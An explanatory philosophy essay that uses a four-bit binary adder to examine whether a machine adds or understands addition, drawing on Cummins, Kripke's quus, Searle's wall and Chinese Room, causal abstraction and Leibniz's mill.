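# Does a machine that adds understand addition?

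## How does a circuit add, and why ask whether it understands?

An adder is a circuit that takes in two binary numbers and outputs their sum. Computer processors and pocket calculators all contain adders. An adder is built from logic gates, devices whose output is in one of two states and depends only on the states of the inputs. Philosophers and cognitive scientists find the adder useful because it does something that counts as mental work when a person does it, yet a beginner can understand how every part works. Two people can agree about every wire in it and still disagree about whether it understands addition, or even whether it adds.

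### Binary digits and gates

In a decimal numeral, each place is worth ten times the place to its right. A binary numeral uses only the digits 0 and 1, and each place is worth twice the one to its right, so the places from right to left are ones, twos, fours, eights and so on. The numeral 1011 therefore stands for one eight, no fours, one two and one one, which makes eleven. Six is 0110, a four and a two, with a zero in front to fill the fourth place.

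A bit is a single binary digit, and in a machine it is the physical state of a component. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes components that are always in one of two states, such as a potential of 4 volts or 7 volts, except briefly while switching. Engineers label one state 1 and the other 0.

Adding takes three kinds of gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. An XOR gate ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when the inputs differ.

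| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### From two bits to four columns

Two bits can be combined in four ways, and three of the sums fit in one digit. The fourth, 1 + 1, is two, written 10 in binary, so the circuit needs a second output for the carry. The online demonstration *Half Adders, Full Adders and Carry* has readers list the four cases and then look down each output column. The sum digits are 0, 1, 1, 0, which match the XOR column of the table above, and the carry digits are 0, 0, 0, 1, which match the AND column. An XOR gate and an AND gate that share the same two inputs can therefore add two bits, and engineers call this circuit a half adder.

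It is only half an adder because it has no input for a carry arriving from the right, and so it can serve only in the rightmost column of a longer sum. Every other column has three bits to add, one from each number and the carry. A full adder handles three. Its first half adder adds a and b, its second adds the carry-in c to that result, and an OR gate merges the two carries into one:

sum = a XOR b XOR c

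carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry bit is 1 when at least two inputs are 1.

| Number of inputs at 1 | Carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each row's output is the number of 1s in its input, written in binary. Virtual Labs' *Adder Circuit* gives this as a formula in which the number of input 1s equals twice the carry plus the sum bit. An OR gate is enough to merge the carries because the two half adders never both carry. If the first carries, a and b are both 1, so its sum bit is 0. That 0 is an input to the second half adder, which therefore cannot carry.

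To add longer numbers, engineers set full adders side by side and connect each one's carry output to the carry input of the adder on its left. Cafiero (2025) builds the four-bit version in *Ripple-carry Adder*, with a constant 0 as the carry into the ones column. Here are the inputs and outputs of each stage when the circuit adds 11 and 6.

| Column | Bit of 11 | Bit of 6 | Carry in | Sum bit | Carry out |
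|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the circuit adds 11 and 6, the ones stage receives a single 1, so it outputs 1 and sends no carry. The twos stage receives two 1s, so it outputs 0 and sends a carry. The fours stage receives that carry and a 1 from the 6, so it also outputs 0 and sends a carry. The eights stage does the same with the new carry and a 1 from the 11. All four stages have their bits of 11 and 6 from the start, but a stage's output is not reliable until the carry from its right has settled, so the answer forms from right to left. The last carry becomes the leading digit of the result, 10001, which is 16 plus 1, or 17.

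Each full adder contains five gates, so the whole circuit has twenty. Each gate receives two bits and outputs one, so no gate receives eleven or six, or produces seventeen. The eights stage receives 1, 0 and 1, and it would receive the same bits if the sum were 13 + 3. The five digits of the answer come from five different gates, and someone who reads only the four sum bits, without the final carry, will see 0001 and conclude that 11 + 6 is 1.

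Even so, the circuit is right about every pair of numbers it can take in, and a few lines of algebra prove it. Number the columns i = 0, 1, 2, 3 from the right, and write a, b, c and s for the bits of the first number, the second number, the carry and the sum. In each column

aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = 2cᵢ₊₁ + sᵢ

Multiply each of these equations by the value of its column (1, 2, 4 or 8) and add up all four. Every carry between neighbouring columns then appears once on each side with the same weight, and cancels. What remains, since the first carry is 0, is

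A + B = S + 16c₄

where A and B are the two numbers, S is the number that the four sum bits spell, and c₄ is the last carry. That covers all 256 pairs without anyone having to try them, and the same reasoning covers a chain of any length.

### Two inferences from the same circuit

According to the argument from mechanism, a circuit does not understand addition, however good its answers, because none of its parts understands anything. An XOR gate has two inputs, an output and a physical regularity that connects them, and nobody supposes that it understands anything. On this view, adding more gates adds no understanding, and the wires only pass states along. The argument depends on the step from the parts to the whole, as does John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

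The opposite view starts from the algebra. The circuit carries exactly where a carry is due, even for pairs of numbers that nobody has ever added, so its correct answers are not luck. A child who used the same right-to-left procedure on sums she had never seen would get some credit for understanding addition, and it is hard to say why a circuit should get none. The obvious reply is that the circuit has this method only because an engineer who understood addition put it there, so the credit may belong to the engineer. But the child also learned carrying from someone else.

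The dispute is older than electronics. In 1645 Pascal, in *Machine d'arithmetique*, advertised a box of wheels that did arithmetic "sans aucun travail d'esprit", without any work of the mind. He wrote that its users didn't have to remember carries and needed only judgment. The mathematician Charles Babbage later designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine, but never completed it. Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, warned in 1843 that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it could "follow analysis". *Sketch of The Analytical Engine* (Menabrea and Lovelace), the memoir to which she attached her notes, calls the machine an automaton and "not a thinking being". A century later, "computer" could still mean a person who calculated for a living. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the digital machine by comparing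 it to such a person, who follows fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them. If following rules blindly rules out understanding, it seems to rule it out for the clerk's work as much as for the machine's.

### What it computes, how, and in what

Anyone who says the circuit does "the same" work as the child has to say in what respect. A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output. Addition pairs (11, 6) with 17, whether people write the numbers in binary, decimal or Roman numerals. An algorithm is a series of steps that leads from the input to the output. The chain of full adders uses one algorithm for addition, and engineers have others. *Half Adders, Full Adders and Carry* explains that the AND of the two bits in a column is 1 when the column will generate a carry whether or not one arrives, and the XOR is 1 when the column would pass along an arriving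 carry. A circuit can use those two facts about every column to work out all the carries at once, instead of waiting for each carry to arrive from the right, so it computes the same function as the chain with a different algorithm.

The implementation is the physical mechanism that carries out the steps. Block's example is an AND gate built from a cat and three mice. When two hungry mice get loose where the cat can see them, the cat strains at its leash hard enough to lift a gate, which lets the third mouse reach the cheese. One loose mouse is not enough to rouse the cat. My Time Machines' *Blaise Pascal* describes how Pascal's machine carried. A fork rose as a wheel turned and dropped as the wheel passed from 9 to 0, which pushed the next wheel forward one step.

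These distinctions matter because a verdict on understanding might depend on any of the three. If only the function counts, all reliable adders have to be treated alike. Block holds that matching inputs and outputs are enough to make two devices the same only for the simplest components, such as gates. He imagines two multipliers that accept and return decimal numbers, one of which converts them to binary and back while the other works in decimal throughout. Their answers never differ, but he denies that they are computationally equivalent.

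### What the bits are about

Intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it, is the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent or stand for them. (Intending to do something is only one example.) A child's thought that eleven and six make seventeen is about numbers. The numeral "17" on her worksheet is also about a number, but only because people use it to mean seventeen, and they could have used it for something else. Block calls this derived intentionality, and the meaning that users give a symbol is its derived meaning. Original meaning is the meaning a representation has for the system it belongs to, and users can't assign it. If a child is thinking of eleven, other people can't make her thought be about another number by agreeing that it is.

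The bits in an adder seem to be a clear case of derived meaning, and ordinary engineering practice shows how loosely they are tied to particular numbers. Processors use the same circuit for negative numbers, under a convention called two's complement, in which the leftmost of the four bits counts for minus eight. Under that convention, 1011 stands for −5, because −8 + 2 + 1 = −5, while 0110 still stands for 6. When the final carry is dropped, as the convention requires, the run traced above computes −5 + 6 = 1 with the same voltages as before.

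Some people think even a simple machine can have original meaning. John McCarthy, who created the programming language LISP, held that a thermostat has intentional states because it can represent and control temperature. The adder is a worse candidate, since a thermostat responds to the warmth of its room, while nothing in the adder's design connects its wires to any group of eleven things.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

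When people say that a calculator "can add", they may mean that it gives correct sums, that it adds, that it knows how to add, or that it understands addition. Much of the disagreement about the circuit comes from switching between these meanings.

The claim that the circuit gives correct sums is only about its outputs, and the algebra proves it, provided that the hardware works and someone reads the result in binary. Correct outputs tell us little about ability. A faulty board with its outputs stuck at 10001, which is binary for 17, gives the right answer to 11 + 6. Someone who can add may also make a mistake. In a sample exchange in Turing's paper, the respondent is asked for 34957 + 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but nobody would conclude from one wrong digit that the respondent cannot add.

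Saying that the device adds means that the process inside it is addition, not just a process whose results people can use as sums. If someone pours eleven millilitres of water into a jug that already holds six, the jug then holds seventeen, but few people would say that the jug adds. The circuit seems a better candidate because it has parts that correspond to digits and carries. Some people dispute even the claim that the circuit adds, pointing out that an AND gate becomes an OR gate if people swap the labels on its two voltages.

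People who know how to add can usually also spot a mistake, switch to another notation, or tell when a problem calls for a sum. The adder does none of this. If one of its gates breaks, it will output wrong sums without detecting the error. It is debatable whether these other abilities are part of knowing how to add or just tend to accompany it in people.

Understanding addition further requires some grasp of what the operation is and why the procedure works, including why the carry goes to the left and why the order of the two numbers makes no difference. Many schoolchildren add correctly for years before they can explain these things. The gap between producing results and understanding them is wider still in a case that Menabrea and Lovelace describe. The French government had ordered enormous logarithmic and trigonometric tables, and Gaspard de Prony, who ran the project, gave the last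 stage to about eighty people, most of whom knew only how to add and subtract. Hardly any of them can have understood the tables that their additions filled, so the gap is not unique to machines.

None of these four claims is about consciousness, or whether there is anything it is like to be the device. Block observes that some bodily sensations are vivid yet represent little or nothing, so experience does not require aboutness. A bookkeeper can also add a column correctly while thinking about lunch. The claim that real understanding requires experience is a further premise that needs its own defence. Without that premise, the fact that an adder feels nothing does not show that it lacks understanding.

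## Does the circuit add, or do people read addition into it?

The proof that the four-bit circuit gives correct sums holds only if someone reads the voltages on its wires as binary numerals. That leaves room to doubt that the circuit adds at all. Perhaps it only changes voltages, and people interpret those changes as addition.

### How can a machine deal in numbers?

Addition is a relation between numbers, and a number is not a voltage, a wheel position or any other state of a machine. Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, therefore distinguishes addition from a function he calls g, which pairs sequences of button presses with displays. For example, g pairs pressing clear, 11, plus, 6 and equals with the display "17". In his terminology, an adding machine satisfies g because the inputs and outputs of g are literally states of the machine. Nothing physical can satisfy addition in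 that sense, but a machine can instantiate addition by satisfying a function whose inputs and outputs people can interpret as those of addition.

Cummins draws this as a picture that reminds him of London's Tower Bridge, which has an upper and a lower span. The lower span is g, and it leads from button presses to a display by physical causes. The upper span is addition, and it leads from a pair of numbers to their sum. The towers are the interpretation, which connects the button presses to 11 and 6 at one end and the display to 17 at the other. A machine is an adder if the spans match, so that going up and across always leads to the same number as going across and up. In symbols, with x for the button presses, y for the display and I for the interpretation:

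g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y)

For the four-bit circuit, x is the pattern of voltages on the eight input wires, y is the pattern on the five output wires, and I is the ordinary rule for reading binary.

The condition is simple, but its "if and only if" rules out a box that just shows its two inputs side by side, so that 11 and 6 produce the display "11 6". Someone could declare that "11 6" means seventeen, that "10 7" also means seventeen, and so on for every pair. The box would then always display a name for the right answer, but the person interpreting the display would be doing all the adding. The box fails the condition because, if "10 7" means seventeen, 11 and 6 must produce that display too, and they don't. The adder meets this requirement because it gives the same output for every pair of inputs that makes seventeen.

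The jug does pass, at least roughly, since it holds seventeen millilitres after someone pours eleven onto six. Cummins would say that the jug satisfies a function without computing it, as a mousetrap does when it is tripped and snaps shut. He keeps "compute" for systems that reach the output by carrying out a series of steps, as the chain of full adders does.

Cummins thinks that a calculator "represents numbers because it adds", and that this dependence is more important than the reverse, in which it adds because its symbols already stand for numbers. Suppose the buttons have the wrong labels and someone has crossed the wires to the display. A display that looks like "5" still means five to us, but in the machine it may correspond to some other number, and we could find out which by looking for an interpretation under which the machine adds. We could not call the display scrambled unless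 its states had a role in the machine apart from what they conventionally mean. Cummins compares this search to the work of an archaeologist who digs up a device, knows from documents that it is an adding machine, and turns the handle more or less at random until some interpretation makes sense of the results.

Cummins calls this thin kind of representation s-representation, with "s" for simulation, and says it is the sense in which a graph represents a set of data. He distinguishes it from the intentionality of thoughts, so his adding machine can represent eleven without thinking of eleven. The philosopher Fred Dretske would also say that the machine's symbols mean nothing to it.

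### The same voltages, other numbers

The archaeologist could find more than one interpretation that fits the circuit. As a small example, an AND gate becomes an OR gate when people swap its labels. In Block's version, the gate outputs 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. If 4 volts means 1 and 7 volts means 0, the gate computes AND. If people swap those labels, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate computes OR.

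Now make the same swap on every wire of the adder while it adds 11 and 6.

| Wires | Usual reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 1011 = 11 | 0100 = 4 |
| Second number | 0110 = 6 | 1001 = 9 |
| Constant carry into the ones column | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 10001 = 17 | 01110 = 14 |

Four and nine make thirteen, so the swapped circuit is not adding its two numbers. It gives one more than their sum, and it does so every time. Swapping the digits of a four-digit numeral turns the number A into 15 − A, because the old and new numerals together have exactly one 1 in each place, and 1111 is fifteen. In the same way, swapping a five-digit output turns it into 31 minus itself. So if x = 15 − A and y = 15 − B, the new output is

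31 − (A + B) = 31 − (15 − x) − (15 − y) = x + y + 1

Swapping 0 and 1 turns every AND gate into an OR gate, every OR gate into an AND gate, and every XOR gate into a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs match, but each full adder still works as a full adder. Its carry bit should be 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. If at least two were 0 before the swap, at least two are 1 now, and the carry bit has also changed from 0 to 1. The sum bit should be 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. If an even number were 1 before, an odd number are 1 now, and the sum bit has changed from 0 to 1 as well. The extra one in the result comes entirely from the wire that engineers fixed at 0 to supply "no carry" to the ones column, which now supplies a carry in every sum.

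On another reading, each numeral stands for two raised to the power of its usual value, so 1011 stands for 2¹¹, or 2,048, and 0110 stands for 2⁶, or 64. The output 10001 stands for 2¹⁷, or 131,072, which is 2,048 times 64. Under this interpretation the circuit multiplies, and it meets Cummins's condition with "times" in place of "plus". Engineers used the same principle for centuries, because a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths.

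Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, say it occurs when a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it actually computes. The contentious part is the claim that there is no fact of the matter. People can agree that the circuit has several readings and still disagree about whether one of them is correct.

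Labels are only one source of the trouble. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* distinguishes how we interpret a system's states from how we group its physical conditions into those states. For example, a gate's wires might be at a low, middle or high voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate is an AND gate if only high counts as 1, and an OR gate if middle does too, even though higher voltages go with 1 in both cases. The adder largely avoids this problem because its wires settle at only two voltages, but the problem about labels remains.

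### Plus or quus?

Swapping the labels changes which numbers a run is about. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a different problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which is that different functions can agree on every run a machine will ever complete. Goff (2021), in *Can Calculators Add?*, explains it with a calculator that cannot handle numbers above 100. Quus is a made-up function that matches plus when both numbers are 100 or less and gives 5 otherwise. Everything the calculator does fits quus as well as it fits plus, so Goff concludes that it is indeterminate whether the calculator is adding. Better calculators only have a higher limit. The four-bit circuit's limit is 15, so all 256 of its possible runs fit both plus and a version of quus that gives x + y when both numbers are below 16 and 5 otherwise.

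Kripke argues that we can't settle which function a machine computes by asking what a bigger version would do, because the bigger version is a different machine and somebody has to decide how to extend the old one. With a fifth full adder in the chain, 16 + 1 comes out as 17, but a builder with quus in mind would add parts that output 5. We also can't infer the function from how the machine tends to behave, because machines break down. When a wire melts and the sums come out wrong, they are wrong compared with what the designer wanted, and a designer who had wanted exactly those outputs would say the device works. So the machine's finite range and its breakdowns both make its function depend on what somebody meant. This doesn't solve Kripke's puzzle, which was how a person can mean plus and not quus.

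Alex Popescu, commenting on Goff's post, objected that engineers know a calculator's mechanism as well as its outputs, and that it is not a mechanism for quus. This is true of the adder. No part of the circuit compares its inputs with 16 or stores a 5 to output, so "check the size, then add or output 5" is a false account of its algorithm. But this does not show that the circuit computes plus over all numbers. Plus and quus are the same function over the 256 pairs that the circuit can take in, and the circuit computes that function. They differ only over pairs that the circuit never receives.

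Calling the circuit an adder therefore involves some idealisation. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan accepts such idealisation for any finite device that people describe as computing a function with infinitely many inputs. She also accepts that a broken device can misrepresent the value of its function. Idealising towards plus is reasonable because the circuit's stages are all alike and one equation for a single column gives the behaviour of a chain of any length, whereas quus needs a new definition whenever someone adds a stage. Kripke's sceptic would answer that a simpler description is still only a description. That answer has force against a claim about what somebody meant, but the claim that the circuit adds need not be of that kind.

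### Would a wall do as well?

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle argued much more generally that, on the textbook definition, everything is a computer, because someone can assign 0s and 1s to the states of anything. Computers seem to differ in this way from carburettors, which people can make out of brass or steel but not pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same form as the program.

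Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall, but would not solve the deeper problem that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". In his view, a voltage is a 1 only if somebody treats it as one, just as a natural object shaped like a chair functions as a chair only if somebody uses it or regards it as one. He also thought it would not help to retreat from the claim that a circuit does sums to the claim that its gates operate on 0s and 1s, since anyone who accepts that multiplication depends on an observer has already accepted the same about the 0s and 1s.

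The position has recent defenders. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, calls symbolic computation a "mapmaker-dependent description" and holds that only an experiencing agent can divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree, and add that even a description that fits a mechanism very well is still a description. All three argue against the idea that computation could produce consciousness, but their premise applies to any adder.

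The wall and the chair need different answers. What is wrong with the wall is that the matching happens after the fact. The wall goes through a series of states, someone pairs them with the steps of a program, and the pairing gives no information about what would have happened with a different input. David Chalmers replied to arguments of this kind in the 1990s that a system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with the right causal relations among them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this more exact. Let L be a causal model of the hardware and H a causal model of the computation. One translation, τ, turns hardware states into computational states, and another, ω, turns each intervention i on the hardware into an intervention on the computation. The models then have to satisfy

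τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Suppose someone interferes with the hardware, lets it run and translates the result. The computation is a causal abstraction of the hardware if this gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the computational model and running the model.

The adder passes this kind of test. If we hold the carry from the twos column to the fours column at 0 while the circuit adds 11 and 6, anyone who can do the sum on paper can predict that the answer will drop by four, from 17 to 13. The circuit does output 01101, which is 13, whereas nobody has a comparable prediction to make about the wall.

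But the swapped reading passes this test too. On that reading, the experimenter has forced the same wire to 1, which adds four to a sum that would have been 14. The output is 10010, which is 18, as it should be. Swapping the labels consistently changes none of the causal relations, so no experiment on the circuit alone can favour x + y over x + y + 1. Chalmers's reply therefore answers the wall example but not the label swap.

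The test also becomes very easy to pass if the translations can be arbitrarily complicated. Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit that takes four bits and works out whether the first two match, whether the last two match, and then whether those two results agree. A rival circuit works out the first result and the final answer, but has no wire for whether the last two bits match. Comparing the two results it does have gives the missing one, so the rival circuit can still be translated into the original. They also report a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues. It shows that, with no restriction on the translations and a few mild assumptions, every neural network that gives the right answers implements every algorithm for the task that could fit inside it.

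Geiger and his co-authors are willing to call all of this implementation in a minimal sense, but they think an explanation should also help to predict what the system does in cases nobody has observed. This requirement favours plus over quus, because plus correctly predicts what happens when someone adds another stage to the chain. It does not count against the swap, because x + y + 1 predicts the longer chain's behaviour equally well.

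### Looking outside the circuit

If nothing inside the circuit determines which reading is correct, something around it might. In his mechanistic account of computation, Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to the larger mechanism that a component belongs to. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes this as an appeal to the component's causal relations with the inputs and outputs next to it, and objects that the indeterminacy can spread to the whole system.

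Suppose a coin machine has two racks with fifteen places each and a tray with thirty-one. Eleven coins in one rack and six in the other set the adder's input wires to 1011 and 0110, and the adder's output makes the machine put seventeen coins in the tray. The number of coins doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the voltages, but we can also count the empty places. There are four and nine in the racks, and fourteen in the tray. The machine therefore computes x + y if we count coins and x + y + 1 if we count empty places. Both descriptions are true, and no further wiring diagram will make either one false.

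The two descriptions differ because the machine exists to pay out coins and nobody has any use for the gaps. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf develop a view of this type in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, on which a system's function in its wider surroundings determines, where necessary, what it computes. An artefact's function presumably comes from the people who make and use it, so this reply concedes part of Searle's point. Other theorists base function on natural selection, which doesn't require people. Bishop and Nasuto fairly object that selection favours mechanisms that do something useful but does not give them a computational description. An animal that lived by handling coins would do equally well whether a biologist described its brain as tracking coins or gaps.

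Shagrir's own solution is that what a system's states represent determines what it computes. He imagines a gate connected to pressure sensors on the left and right sides of a robot arm's grasping surface. The gate's output is low when both inputs are low and high otherwise. In the first set-up, high voltages represent pressure, so a high output represents pressure on at least one side, and the OR function explains how the arm moves. In the second, the gate is the same but low voltages represent pressure, so a low output represents pressure on both sides, and the AND function explains how the arm moves.

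The example makes a good case that something outside the gate matters, but a weaker case that it is representation, because the two arms also differ causally, such as in which voltage a sensor sends when pressed. Shagrir's view is also hard to combine with Cummins's. If a machine represents numbers because it adds, we cannot also say, without circularity, that it adds rather than computes something else because of the numbers it represents. Shagrir can say that the users of a pocket calculator supply the content, but then the calculator's adding depends on its users.

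Egan instead distinguishes two kinds of content. A device's mathematical content consists of the numbers or other mathematical objects in the function it computes, and is part of the theory of the device. Its cognitive content is what its states are about in a particular setting, such as edges in a visual scene. Egan regards cognitive content as a gloss that helps people follow the explanation. A component that smooths a curve computes the same function whether it sits in a visual system or an auditory one. The number of possible interpretations doesn't worry Egan ("mappings are cheap", she writes), because a useful one has to help explain some ability. But Shagrir's two arms each have a useful interpretation, and the two interpretations differ. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan states the objection to her view that if content is a gloss and content determines which function a system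 computes, then the computational description is partly a gloss as well.

Several of the philosophers Shagrir lists, including Piccinini in his later work, avoid the problem by denying that the interpretation is part of a computational theory at all. On their view, AND and OR are two names for what one gate does, and anyone who asks which of them it really computes is mistaking a difference in notation for a difference in the device. This view suits gates well, but applied to the adder it means that the circuit computes a certain pattern of voltages and that we supply its connection with numbers.

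### How much do the rival readings differ?

Some facts about the four-bit circuit stay the same under every reading that meets Cummins's condition. Its 256 possible pairs of inputs lead to exactly 31 different outputs, and fourteen of those pairs lead to the output that people usually read as 17. If the labels are swapped, those fourteen pairs all give 14, and if the numerals are read as powers of two, they all give 131,072. No such reading can split that group or merge it with another. If the circuit had only one XOR gate for each column, nothing would carry, and it would have only sixteen possible outputs. Adding all 256 pairs requires 31 different answers, so no relabelling could make this stripped circuit do it.

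Searle could correctly point out that someone had to choose voltages as the relevant states before counting anything. But the wires settle at two distinct levels whether or not anyone is interested, and the count requires only that the levels differ, not a decision about which one is 1. The circuit is more like his chair-shaped object than his wall. Perhaps nothing is a chair until someone sits on it, but most objects make bad chairs because of their own properties.

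The rival readings describe the same circuit in different terms, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. A fixed rule converts each reading into the others, and the hardware's behavior is the same under all of them. But they differ in substance as claims about numbers, since a shopkeeper who reads 14 when the bill comes to 17 loses money. The circuit does add, if adding means instantiating addition and reaching answers by steps that correspond to columns and carries. The stronger claim, that addition is the one thing the circuit does regardless of how people use it, is false. Bishop and Nasuto concede that fewer readings remain consistent as a system becomes more complex, but they insist that some dependence on the interpreter always remains.

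In one respect, brains have a better claim to be adding than machines do. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, holds that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective, but that what the brain represents need not be. A child can count coins or gaps, tell someone which she is counting, and notice when she has mixed them up. The coin machine goes through the same states whether coins or gaps are being counted. Searle says that a human clerk consciously follows the rules of a calculation, which explains what the clerk writes down, whereas a machine only behaves as if it were following them. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, argue that the methods researchers use to confirm hypotheses in physics can also single out one computational account of a cognitive system.

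Brains are harder to exempt from the quus argument. Goff points out that a brain also has a largest number it can deal with, so its physical workings fit some version of quus as well as they fit plus. Yet he is certain that he is adding when he does arithmetic, and he concludes that mathematical thought is not reducible to the physical functioning of the brain. One reader replied that a person differs from a calculator in having beliefs about which function to compute, and that an electronic system could have such beliefs too. Goff's argument survives this reply, because the beliefs would also have to be about plus and not quus, and on a physical account they would be states of the same finite brain. The reader also questioned Goff's certainty that he is adding, doubting that there is any ultimate fact about which function a person computes. Either way, anyone who uses quus to show that the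 circuit doesn't add needs to explain how a finite brain can.

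## If no part knows the sum, can the whole know it?

Even if the circuit adds, it may not understand addition, and the argument from mechanism is the most familiar reason for thinking that it doesn't. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. The four-bit adder consists of twenty gates and the wires that connect them.
2. No gate and no wire understands addition.
3. If no part of a thing understands addition, the thing does not understand addition.
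4. Therefore the adder does not understand addition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone disputes the first two. Premise 3, which moves from the parts to the whole, needs a defence.

### Weight, adding and magnetism

A whole can have a property that all of its parts lack. No gate in the circuit can add two four-bit numbers, but the twenty gates together can. So even if no gate knows the sum, it doesn't follow from that alone that the circuit doesn't know it. To conclude that something is true of a whole merely because it is true of every part is to commit the fallacy of composition.

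The rule holds for some properties, such as weight. If every gate and wire weighed nothing, the circuit would weigh nothing. But weight, unlike adding, doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. If someone unsoldered the gates and put all the parts in a bag, they would weigh the same but no longer add.

Understanding seems closer to adding than to weight, because it depends on how the parts are arranged. If a surgeon shuffled a brain's cells at random, the brain would weigh the same, but nobody would expect it to understand arithmetic. The right arrangement may not be enough, though. A bar magnet stops being one if enough heat disturbs the alignment of its atoms, but lining up wooden beads doesn't make a magnet, so both the arrangement and the atoms matter. An adder's gates, as Block's cat and mice showed, can be made of anything that switches in the right way. So even if premise 3 fails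 as a general rule, we still have to ask whether understanding can arise in parts of any kind, like adding, or only in parts of a special kind, like magnetism.

### Leibniz's mill

The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) argued for something like premise 3 without relying on the general rule. In a passage from section 17 of his *Monadology*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another" and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance (one without parts), never to a compound or a machine.

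Leibniz's argument is about explanation. He claims that the visitor could learn how all the cogs move one another and still have no idea why the machine perceives anything.

The same walk through an enlarged adder gives a more mixed result. Every wire has a lamp that lights when the wire is at 1, and the circuit is adding 11 and 6. A visitor sees lamps go on and off and nothing that looks like 17. But if she has a plan of the building and can read binary, she can follow the carry from the twos room to the fours room and explain why the last five lamps show 10001, the binary for 17. Her first impression was poor evidence that the circuit wasn't adding, because she didn't yet know what to look for.

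She knows what to look for with addition because she has the column equation. Nobody has an equation like that for understanding, so Leibniz's mill argument keeps some of its force. But it applies equally to brains. Someone who walked between the neurons of an enlarged brain would see at best squirts of neurotransmitters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Leibniz could accept that, since he didn't believe that any material compound perceives. But people who think brains understand arithmetic can't use the argument against the adder without also using it against brains.

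### The Chinese Room

The best-known modern relative of the mill is the Chinese Room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used it to argue against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say no, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's program could do the same.

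Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back when certain other shapes come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the shapes he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, and the people outside find them as good as his answers to questions about English stories. Yet he understands only the English stories. He concludes that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, because he has carried out every step himself.

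Turing had used a similar arrangement in the 1940s without drawing that conclusion. He wrote a chess program for a person to carry out on paper, and the person didn't have to know chess, or even that the symbols stood for moves in a game.

Searle argues that if the program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese, and that he could run it without understanding any. This is not quite the argument from mechanism, because parts and wholes matter only once someone asks whether he runs the program or is just a part of what runs it.

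People say that an adding machine knows how to add and subtract but not divide, or that a door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. In the same paper, Searle calls this a natural metaphor, because tools are extensions of our purposes. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees. For example, he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing, because "they are not in that line of business", and that the computer with Schank's program understands nothing either.

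Searle gives only a little argument for his claim about adding machines. Against McCarthy's view that thermostats have beliefs, he replies that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and that a thermostat can have nothing of the kind. He adds that if most of the machines in a room have beliefs, a theory of belief can't explain what is special about minds. Otherwise he asserts, and admits he is asserting, that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and adding machines don't. That may be a sensible place to start, but someone who cites the Chinese Room as proof that an adder understands nothing reverses Searle's reasoning. He assumed that the adding machine understands nothing and used that to say how little the computer understands.

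### The man and the system

According to the systems reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the larger system he belongs to does. That system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols. Jack Copeland, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accuses Searle of a "fallacy involved in moving from part to whole". He finds the fallacy even more glaring in a later version of the argument, in which a gymnasium full of people does the work.

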